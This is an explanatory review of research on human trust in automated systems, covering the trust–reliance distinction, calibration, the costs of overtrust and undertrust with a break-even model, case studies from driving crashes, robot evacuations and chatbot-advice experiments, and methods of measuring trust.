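# Human trust in automated systems: how it is measured and modelled, and the risks of too much and too little

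## What trust in automation means and how it differs from reliance

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach a goal, when they cannot be sure that it will and could be harmed if it does not. Researchers began to measure it in earnest in the 1980s, as computers grew more capable and reached far more people. They studied it first in process control, then in driving and robotics, and most recently among people who ask language models for advice. Throughout, the practical worry has largely been that people rely on machines that are about to fail and turn down help from machines that would have done the job well.

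A driver is on a motorway in a car that steers itself and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. A message arrives on her phone, and she has to decide whether to read it or keep her eyes on the road. Her trust is her attitude towards the car, or how strongly she expects it to get her safely through the next ten seconds. The car's trustworthiness is how well it deserves that trust on this stretch of road and in this weather, whatever she thinks. Reliance is what she does, which a passenger could observe. If she reads the message, she is relying on the car to drive.

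Trust and reliance often occur together, but a person can have one without the other. A driver might trust her car's automation completely and still watch the road because the law requires it. She might also distrust the automation but look away from the road to read a message from her child's school.

### Attitude and act

Lee and See (2004) give the usual definition in *Trust in Automation*. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Earlier writers had called trust a belief, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See distinguished these using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Intention and reliance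 also depend on other factors, such as workload and the operator's self-confidence (belief in their own ability to do the task unaided). For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but never have time to switch it on.

In management research, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) offer a rival definition. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, they define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", whether or not the first can monitor the second. This is closer to an intention than an attitude, but they also insist that trust is not the act itself, since being willing to take a risk comes before taking it and may not lead to it. They also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because he knows their manager would punish foul play. A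 boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring it to her. Both distinctions apply to machines. A pilot's use of the autopilot shows little about her trust in it if company rules require her to use it, and a steering system that fails on every sharp bend is predictable but doesn't deserve trust on those bends.

Lee and See credit Thomas Sheridan with suggesting in 1975 that trust might govern how people use machines. Bonnie Muir developed the idea in the 1980s. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), her 1987 proposals included making a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive and correcting trust that had settled at the wrong level. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators did the control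 task by hand when they distrusted the automation, and they monitored it less the more they trusted it.

Trust looks like a good stand-in for reliance on that evidence, but a worse one in studies of AI advice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who thought aloud while comparing sources put high trust in human experts but relied on them little, and did the reverse with AI. The paper suggests that the students' trust depended on their judgements of each source's knowledge, while their reliance depended on social barriers to asking. These interviews show that trust and reliance can differ, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

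In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report figures for reliance. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with a language model that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, and then answered again. When the experimenters told participants after each conversation whether they had been right, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Jones and colleagues describe these results in terms of "trust", but they counted how often participants switched to the assistant's answer. They asked about trust separately, in a survey at the end.

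Confusing trust with reliance is a common mistake, and it matters more outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs record what users typed next but omit most of what they believed and went on to decide.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues argue that people judge each other's trustworthiness by ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See compare these with three bases of trust in a machine, which they call performance, process and purpose.

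| Trust in a person | Trust in a machine | What the driver might know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in a particular domain | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | The car has held its lane on her commute for a year |
| Integrity: keeping to principles the truster accepts | Process: how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | The car steers by the painted lane markings |
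| Benevolence: wanting to do the truster good | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether this use falls within their intent | The maker designed the system for motorways |

The last column suggests why performance alone is a weak basis for trust. She can't tell from a year of trouble-free driving how the car will handle roadworks where the crew has covered the markings. If she also knows that the car steers by those markings, she can anticipate the problem. Lee and See add that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases but can be volatile when it has only one.

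Definitions of trust between people do not apply perfectly to machines. Mayer and colleagues limit theirs to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, and most drivers would not say that of a steering system. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, call this the part of Mayer's model that transfers least well, since people may not see a machine as having integrity or benevolence. "Purpose" avoids the problem by referring to the designers' intentions instead of the machine's. People seem able to judge performance, process and purpose separately. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, a small pilot, participants gave one system 3.62 out of 5 for performance, 4.12 for process and 4.40 for purpose.

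The two frameworks also use "trustworthiness" differently. Mayer's three factors describe *perceived* trustworthiness, which is the truster's belief, whereas for machines the word refers to a property of the system itself. People trust a machine too much when they believe it is more trustworthy than it is.

### Disposition, situation and learning

People differ in how much they trust the same automated system, and each person's trust changes over time. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers and sorted this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. For example, a driver may trust a car's automation on a dry afternoon but not on a wet night. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a particular system and has experienced with it.

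A person's disposition to trust matters most at the beginning. Mayer and colleagues propose that it sets the level of trust before the person has any information about the other party, and Kohn and colleagues note that its effect fades with experience. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people more inclined to trust automation were better at noticing its failures when its reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that high-trust people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say this needs more study.

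### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust above what the system warrants, and undertrust is trust below it. (Lee and See call the second "distrust", a word that other researchers use for something else, as the last part of this section explains.)

Parasuraman and Riley introduced the matching terms for behaviour in 1997, defining misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. Misuse can include failing to monitor the automation, and disuse is often caused by false alarms. Lee and See's example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

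Overtrust tends to produce misuse and undertrust tends to produce disuse, but misuse and disuse also have other causes, so the attitude and the behaviour need separate names. Operators sometimes fail to recognise that they can choose between the automated and the manual way of working, according to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002). Operators who use automation only because they did not notice they could turn it off have not overtrusted it.

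A designer should aim for trust that matches the car's abilities rather than as much trust as possible, because trust steers the driver's reliance, and reliance helps her only where the car copes. If something raises her trust across the board, she will look away more often on easy stretches, where this does little harm, but also where the lane markings are covered, where it may kill her. Muir and Moray found that people monitor a machine less when they trust it more, so those who trust it most are the least likely to be watching when it fails. If the driver trusts the car too little, she does all the work herself and gets no benefit from the system.

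The same reasoning now appears in work on language models. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) takes appropriate reliance as the goal for health questions. It adds that people looking for health information often cannot check the answer they get, so the decision that matters may be whether to ask a model at all.

Calibration is harder to establish than to define, because trust scores and success rates are in different units. Researchers have to decide, for example, whether a 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire matches a 94% success rate. Beltrão and colleagues tried to set such standards for a scale of people's propensity to trust technology, using 938 survey responses about facial recognition by police and biometric payment. They recommend a moderate-to-high range of scores and treat "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. That is a sensible warning sign, but the respondents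 had only watched short videos about the systems, and no score can establish overtrust unless one also knows how good the system is.

Trust can also match a system's average performance and still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose the driver trusts her car moderately everywhere, but the car is excellent on motorways and poor in roadworks. She then trusts it too little on motorways and too much in roadworks. Lee and See use two further terms to describe this problem. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run.

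### Trust as a variable

Describing trust as too high or too low assumes that it is a quantity. It has a level, so a person can trust a system more today than yesterday, and that level can change during use. For example, Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly during a simulated automated drive in which the car handed control back to the driver and, for some participants, malfunctioned.

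Trust has causes and effects too. In symbols, with T for trust, X for what the person has just seen the system do, R for reliance and Z for everything else that bears on the decision (workload, time pressure, self-confidence):

T(next) = f(T(now), X)

R = g(T(now), Z)

In the first line, experience changes trust from its previous level. In the second, trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. Competing models of trust differ in the forms they give f and g, which these lines leave unspecified.

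Kohn and colleagues stress that researchers cannot observe trust directly and must infer it from things it affects, such as questionnaire answers, choices or bodily signals. Each of these also has other causes. A driver may grip the wheel because she distrusts the car, or because she has just seen a lorry swerve. Any figure for someone's trust is therefore an estimate that depends on assumptions about how trust affects what is measured.

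### One quantity or several

The main doubt is whether trust is a single quantity, T, that can be estimated. Mayer and colleagues had already said that trust is specific to a domain, since someone may trust an engineer to do the analysis but not to deal with the customer.

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how trust in a machine carries over from one task to another. They had 32 people rate, from 1 to 7, their trust that a household robot or a simulated self-driving car could do various tasks. The participants then watched it succeed twice or fail twice, and rated it again. In the second ratings, trust in the household robot differed by only 0.28 points on average between the task they had watched and others in the same category, such as picking up a different object. Between categories, such as picking up objects and finding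 its way round a room, the gap was 1.78 points. The driving results showed the same pattern. What people saw also shifted their trust in the other category, though by less. A single trust score therefore leaves out large differences between tasks, and a separate score for each task would leave out this spillover. Soh and colleagues propose treating trust as a function that gives a level for every task, with similar tasks getting similar levels.

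The participants were few and young, and the robots failed only in mild ways. Still, the result fits ordinary experience, and it matters most for general-purpose systems. A single trust score may be adequate for lane-keeping, but it will probably work much less well for a language model that the same person asks about a tax form and a rash.

Distrust can be seen as the low end of trust (the one-dimensional view) or as a separate attitude (the two-dimensional view). On the second view, a person can strongly trust and distrust a system at the same time, an idea that *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) links to phrases such as "trust but verify" and "healthy distrust". If trust and distrust are separate, a designer could make users warier without making them trust the system less. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites a count in which only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction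 measured distrust.

Questionnaire evidence doesn't clearly show whether distrust is the opposite of trust or a separate attitude. The designers of a widely used trust scale meant its items to measure a single dimension from distrust to trust, but later analyses, which *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reviews, found two correlated factors. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) asks whether such a split reflects two attitudes or an artefact of measurement. The scale can't distinguish between these explanations because its five distrust items are all negative statements ("The system is deceptive") and its other seven are all positive, so people who respond differently to negative wording would produce the same two factors. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, trust and distrust items correlate at −0.79, which means they share about 62% of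 their variance and are close to, but not quite, opposite ends of one dimension.

Some people who report both trust and distrust in a system may also be thinking of different tasks. A driver who says she both trusts and distrusts her car may only mean that she trusts it on the motorway but not in roadworks. If so, a separate trust rating for each task would describe her view without a second dimension for distrust. A better test would ask about trust and distrust in the same task, with positively and negatively worded questions for each.

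## What overtrust and undertrust each cost

Trusting a system too much or too little has consequences only if it changes what a person does, and how serious they are depends on the stakes. For example, a driver who thinks her car's lane-keeping fails once in a thousand miles, when it really fails once in two thousand, may drive exactly as she would if she knew the true rate.

### The break-even rule

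An office worker can let a program file an invoice or file it herself. The program gets it right with probability p. A correct filing is worth G to her, a wrong one costs her L, and doing the job herself is worth M. If she relies on the program, she can expect pG − (1 − p)L on average, so she should rely on it when

pG − (1 − p)L > M

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > M + L, and so

p > (M + L) / (G + L)

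The right-hand side is the break-even reliability, the probability of success above which relying on the system is better than doing the task oneself.

If a correct filing saves her £1 worth of time and a wrong one costs £9 to put right, both measured against filing by hand, then G = 1, L = 9 and M = 0, and break-even is 0.9. At that level, out of ten filings, nine savings of £1 offset one £9 mistake.

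If the program is right 80% of the time but she believes it is right 95% of the time, she will use it and lose an average of £1 per invoice (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). If the program is right 95% of the time but she believes the figure is 85%, she will file by hand and miss out on an average gain of 50p per invoice (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5). She is less likely to notice this second loss, because nothing goes wrong.

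| True reliability | Her belief | What she does | Average value of relying | Her loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Relies | −£1.00 | £1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | Refuses | +£0.50 | £0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | Refuses | −£1.00 | None |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | Relies | +£0.50 | None |
| 0.89 | 0.91 | Relies | −£0.10 | £0.10 |

If she thinks the 80% program is right only half the time, her estimate is far too low but does no harm, because she should refuse the program even at 80%. A wrong estimate does harm only when it and the true reliability are on opposite sides of break-even. The loss is then (G + L) times the gap between the true reliability and break-even, no matter how far off the estimate was.

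The same mistake can therefore matter in one job and not in another. Suppose she believes a program is right 95% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time. If an error loses only as much as a success gains, break-even is 0.5 and she should use the program either way. If break-even is 0.99, she would refuse it either way. The mistake harms her only in jobs whose break-even lies between 0.80 and 0.95, because there she uses a program she should refuse.

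Doing the job herself is often risky too. If she succeeds with probability q and the stakes are the same, then M = qG − (1 − q)L and the condition reduces to p > q, so she should leave the job to whichever of them is right more often. Her self-confidence then matters as much as her trust, because she will refuse a good program if she overrates herself or underrates the program.

The rule assumes that reliance is all or nothing and that p is the same for every case. In practice, people can often rely on a system partly, or only for some cases. A driver chooses how often to look up, so even slightly too much trust may mean she looks at the road one time fewer. Someone who can tell easy invoices from hard ones should leave some to the program and keep others, whatever the program's average performance.

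### Rare failures and a crash in San Antonio

Where an error can kill, the break-even reliability is so close to 1 that a driver can't learn from experience whether her car is above it. Suppose a crash would be a million times as bad for her as a look at the navigation screen is good. She should look away only if fewer than about one glance in a million ends in a crash. After 1,000 glances without a crash, she can rule out (with 95% confidence) only crash rates above about 3 in 1,000, so the true rate could still be thousands of times too high.

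The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a death of this kind in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On a February evening in 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver takes his hands off the wheel but has to keep watching the road. The Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the man inside. The Ford's driver neither braked nor steered, although the Honda should have been in view for about 12 seconds and a driver ahead had swerved round it.

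The car recorded where the driver was looking. It warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, and his final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. (The NTSB gives his total time looking ahead in those five seconds as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another.) The monitoring system still classed him as attentive because even a brief glance at the road reset its timer.

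The NTSB blamed distraction by the screen and "overreliance on and complacency with the vehicle's automation". But overreliance is a behaviour, and nobody measured the driver's trust. He told Ford he had definitely been paying attention, and later declined the NTSB's requests for an interview. The investigators also thought he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. Overtrust is a plausible explanation of his behaviour, but drivers of ordinary cars look at screens too, and someone can know a system's limits without thinking about them at the time.

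Other things went wrong as well. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, and the Ford's emergency braking did not detect the Honda. The NTSB also found overreliance in a second BlueCruise crash, which killed two people in Philadelphia eight days later. That driver was drunk, was probably using her phone and was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so it is much harder to say what her trust in the car contributed.

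Even drivers whose trust is well calibrated will probably miss some failures. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watched very short clips of driving. They could usually spot a hazard from less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one, but they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% did. A driver who seldom has to intervene will be poor at noticing when she must, and knowing the car's exact failure rate may not help her much.

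### Following a robot that has already failed

The driver in San Antonio may never have seen his car fail to detect a stationary vehicle. One might expect people to be more careful with a machine they have already seen fail.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot guide in an emergency. Each participant first did an ordinary task with the robot to see how it behaved. The researchers then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and every participant followed the robot's instructions. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), that his team had expected only some people to trust it. A later paper from the same line of research, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*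 (2022), reports that people tended to follow the robot in emergencies regardless of its earlier mistakes.

The emergency seems to have mattered, because participants in other experiments without one did not trust a robot that had made mistakes (Computerworld, 2016). People in a hurry may follow whatever guidance is nearest, or people in a burning building may assume that someone competent put the robot there. Participants may also have assumed that no university would lead them into a real fire. If so, following the robot was sensible, and people would trust it with their lives less than the experiment suggests.

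The 2022 paper lists several influences that nobody had yet explored, including people's existing attitudes to automation and how human the robot looks. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, 2023) mentions simulation experiments in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions, so the finding that everyone follows a faulty robot may not hold in a busy building.

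### Wrong advice from chatbots

Researchers can decide which of a chatbot's answers are wrong and count how often people accept them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone. The other 238 could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give correct answers to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confident wrong answers to the others.

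When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These figures exclude the nearly half of puzzles for which participants didn't open the chat. Across all puzzles, people working alone got 45.8% right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny. The break-even rule suggests that part of this behaviour, consulting the chatbot at all, was reasonable, because the chatbot was right about half the time and people working alone did slightly worse than that. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, so people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time did a little better overall than people without one. But they did poorly at telling its good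 answers from its bad ones, on puzzles they could have checked with simple arithmetic. They were also more confident than people working alone, at 77.0% against 65.3%.

In this experiment, reliance was linked to trust. Participants who scored higher on a short trust questionnaire opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong advice. But they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so their scores may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot.

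In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Payment and feedback can therefore make people more selective, though these participants still accepted most of the wrong advice.

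*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

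Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Some newer models they tried often got all but the hardest one right. The results therefore don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, and nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the AI is usually right. The choice of questions does rule out the usual defence of following AI, that its advice tends to be good. Among participants with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that asked about it.

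Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Here G = L and M = 0, so break-even is 0.5, and anyone who expected to be right less than half the time should have declined. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, participants with AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and about 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents a question. Participants without AI declined 41%, got 27% right, and lost about half a cent a question.

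The participants had no way of knowing that the AI was so bad at film details. Anyone who thought it was right more than half the time applied the rule correctly to a false belief, which would be overtrust in the strict sense. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask how much people trusted the AI, and they leave other explanations open. For example, having an answer available may make committing to one feel less risky, or fluent wording may stop people from noticing their own doubt.

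### False alarms and visible errors

Undertrust is easiest to imagine with alarms. Parasuraman and Riley observed that people often neglect automation because it has given them false alarms, but it is less clear how much of this neglect is a mistake.

Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm sounds for 99% of faults and for 1% of checks without a fault. In 100,000 checks, there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound in 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real, even though the alarm gives the correct result in 99% of checks. An operator who concludes that nearly all the alarms are false is therefore correct.

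She may still be wrong to ignore it. Since about one alarm in eleven is real, answering is worthwhile whenever a missed fault would be more than about eleven times as bad as a check. If checking takes a minute and a missed fault ruins a day's production, she should answer every alarm, even though most will be false. If checking means shutting down the plant, ignoring some alarms may be reasonable. A count of ignored alarms therefore can't show undertrust unless one also knows how disruptive the checks are and how much damage the faults do.

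People also often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Shaw and Nave discuss this work alongside a 2019 finding by Logg, Minson and Moore that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks. Both findings can be true, since someone may initially trust an algorithm and turn against it after its first visible error.

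Whether giving up is a mistake depends on how much the person has already seen. The invoice program from earlier has a break-even of 0.9. If the office worker has seen it file 95 of 100 invoices correctly and it then makes another error, its record is 95 out of 101, or 94%, and she should keep using it. If she has seen only five correct filings and then an error, its record is 83%, and stopping is defensible on so little evidence. A mistaken decision to stop tends to last, because she no longer sees the invoices the program would have filed correctly, so nothing prompts her to go back.

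### Face matching: both errors in the same people

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) shows the harm undertrust does when people know how accurate a system is. The researchers asked 160 people whether pairs of photographs of strangers showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 with the decision of a simulated face-recognition system on the screen. The system was right on 38 of those 40. The researchers told participants in advance that it was 95% accurate, and excluded anyone who couldn't recall the figure afterwards.

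Participants averaged 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system's help, which was still worse than the algorithm would have done by itself.

The average participant made both kinds of error. The figures imply that they corrected about 1.1 of the system's two mistakes but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct decisions. The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system gained more from it than the 30 who said they didn't, with a median improvement of 10 percentage points against 6.25. The trusting group also caught fewer of its mistakes, an average of 1.06 out of two compared with 1.33. Trust helped overall because the system made far more correct decisions than mistakes. However, Carragher and colleagues could not assign people to trust or distrust the system, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

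The participants' general beliefs don't explain why they overruled the system so often. On average they put its accuracy at 88% and their own at 64%. Both estimates were too low, but anyone who held them and had no other information should still have accepted every decision. Participants could also see the faces, though, and a pair may have looked so obviously alike that they trusted their own judgment over the system's.

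Overruling the system is also the only way to beat it. Fifteen participants got all 40 pairs right with its help, by rejecting its two mistakes and accepting its other 38 answers. Beforehand, only 12 of the 160 participants predicted that they would score above 95%, and most expected to do worse than the system they went on to overrule.

The participants were members of the public working online, and they were told whether a decision was right only in three examples at the start. Experienced border officers might do better or worse. Carragher and colleagues also added errors to the system's decisions that the real algorithm had not made. A person using a more accurate system would have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly override.

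### Which error is likelier

Counting errors across these studies would not show whether overtrust or undertrust is more common, because the study designs largely determined which error people could make. Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was nearly always wrong, so almost any reliance on it was a mistake. In the study by Carragher and colleagues, the system was nearly always right, and people could err almost only by departing from its answers. Crash investigations are similarly biased, because the NTSB has no reason to open an inquiry when a driver steers by hand on a road that her car could have handled.

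The studies suggest that people are more likely to accept a machine's answer when they have little knowledge of their own to check it against. Few people in the film experiments could have been sure of the details, and they accepted what the AI gave them. When people had two photographs in front of them, they overruled a system they had been told was right 95% of the time. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

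Feedback helps people tell good advice from bad, as it did for participants in the study by Jones and colleagues. Outside the laboratory, people who rely on a system may eventually see it fail, but those who refuse to use it never see when it would have succeeded. Experience should therefore correct overtrust more readily than undertrust, unless failures are so rare or so hard to recognise that people learn of them too late.

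It is less certain that urgency causes overtrust than the evacuation robot study suggests. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds for each puzzle, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a time limit. The limit did make people worse at solving the puzzles alone. If hurry by itself made people trust machines more, they should also have followed wrong advice more often. However, a fire alarm may affect people differently from a countdown on a screen.

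In one of the film experiments, people were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. Participants who stood to win or lose 10 cents a question consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when there was no money involved, and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. These stakes were too small to show what people would do if their health or savings were at risk.

Undertrust is still harder to document than overtrust because the loss is a benefit that people never received. To measure it, a researcher has to know what the system would have done if the person had used it. Carragher and colleagues knew this because they had chosen all the system's answers themselves. A factory where the operators have switched off a controller may have no record of what the controller would have done.

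## Measuring trust by questionnaire and by behaviour

Researchers need to measure trust before they can say that someone trusts a machine too much, and they usually do this by asking people questions or watching what they do. Questions measure the attitude more directly, but people may misremember it or may never have thought about it. Behaviour is easier to record, but it also depends on things like workload, risk and company rules.

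### Questionnaires

One of the oldest trust questionnaires has four questions, which Lee and Moray based on Muir's work. Operators rate how predictable a machine is, how far they can depend on it, how much faith they have in its future behaviour, and how much they trust it overall. Petkac, Sato and colleagues recount in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) that Muir and Moray tested whether operators would base their trust first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, though two later papers dispute this. Kohn and colleagues note that answers about predictability and dependability closely followed answers about overall trust, which may be why many researchers now ask only the overall question.

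The best-known questionnaire is the checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Kohn and colleagues found that automation researchers cite it more than any other, and *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most commonly used for AI. People rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system". Researchers either reverse the scores of the five distrust statements and combine all twelve into one score, or report trust and distrust separately.

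The checklist has known weaknesses. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires about robots, note that the checklist's designers tested single words but never reported how they turned them into the whole statements in the finished version. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version skews answers towards positive ratings. This may do little harm when a researcher compares two systems, because the bias should raise both scores. It matters much more when the researcher wants to know whether people trust one system too much, because the bias may account for part of a high score.

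Newer questionnaires separate the parts of trust more carefully. TOAST (the Trust in Automated Systems Test) has nine items, which cover how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. The MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust), designed with robots in mind, has sixteen items, some about performance and some about moral qualities. People can skip any question that makes no sense for the machine they are rating, so a driver can rate her car's steering as reliable without deciding whether it is ethical. Another scale for robots has people estimate what percentage of the time the robot will behave in certain ways. These estimates are easier to compare with a robot's success rate than a score out of seven is.

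Two questionnaires about trust may not measure the same thing. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024), Yamani, Long and colleagues compared the Jian checklist with a scale that Chancey and colleagues built around performance, process and purpose, and concluded that the two measure different constructs. The problem is worse for questions that researchers write themselves. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers use these more than any published scale, often as a single item such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" Results from these questions are hard to compare because nobody has checked that they measure the same attitude.

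### Repeated ratings and the area under the trust curve

A long questionnaire only fits before or after a task, so it misses how trust changes during it. To catch those changes, some researchers ask one short question many times. Others have people press a button to report whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last report. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants watched a simulated robot and could move a trust slider at any time, so the timing of each move hinted at what had caused it. But a slider that stays still is ambiguous, because the person's trust may not have changed or they may have been too busy to move it.

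A series of ratings can be drawn as a curve, and the area under it describes trust over the whole task. Suppose two drivers rate their trust from 0 to 100 every ten minutes:

| | Start | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 40 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Driver B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The area under the line between two neighbouring ratings is their average multiplied by the time between them. For driver A, the first stretch is (40 + 80)/2 × 10 = 600, and the others are 850, 850 and 700, for a total of 3,000. Driver B's total is 2,400. Dividing each total by 40 minutes gives an average trust of 75 for A and 60 for B. Both drivers would have given a rating of 60 at the end of the drive, so a single question then would not have shown the difference.

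Researchers can also compare the curve with the system's reliability. If the car could handle 70% of situations throughout, driver A's average trust of 75 is only 5 points too high. But her trust was 30 points too low at the start and 20 points too high halfway through, and these errors largely cancel out in the average. The comparison also assumes that a trust rating of 70 means the driver expects a 70% success rate, which is only safe if the question asked for a success rate.

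People's ratings of their trust in a machine depend partly on how reliable it is. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people worked with an automated aid for 40 trials, and those with a more reliable aid trusted it more at the end. People who had been more inclined to trust automation before they started also trusted the aid more at the end, so two people can give different ratings to equally reliable machines.

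Single ratings are less established than full questionnaires. Researchers usually check a questionnaire by seeing whether its items agree with each other, which is impossible with a single item. Kohn and colleagues recommend taking the item from a validated scale instead of inventing a new one. Frequent questions interrupt the task and may make a driver think about her trust more than she otherwise would.

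### What people do with the system

Behaviour avoids the interruptions, since researchers can often record it without the person noticing. The difficulty is working out why she did it.

| Measure | What researchers record | How they read it | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Leaving the system alone when it gives no warning | More trust | Being too busy to step in; having no way to take over |
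| Compliance | Following a recommendation or an alarm | More trust | Already having the same opinion; a rule that requires it |
| Intervention | Taking control back | Less trust | Having time to spare; high stakes; a liking for manual control |
| Verification | Checking the system's work | Less trust | Boredom; checks that take no effort |
| Delegation | Handing over a task one could do oneself | More trust | Low self-confidence; a tedious task |
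| Response time | Reacting slowly to a problem in the system's part of the task | More trust | Tiredness; being busy with something else |

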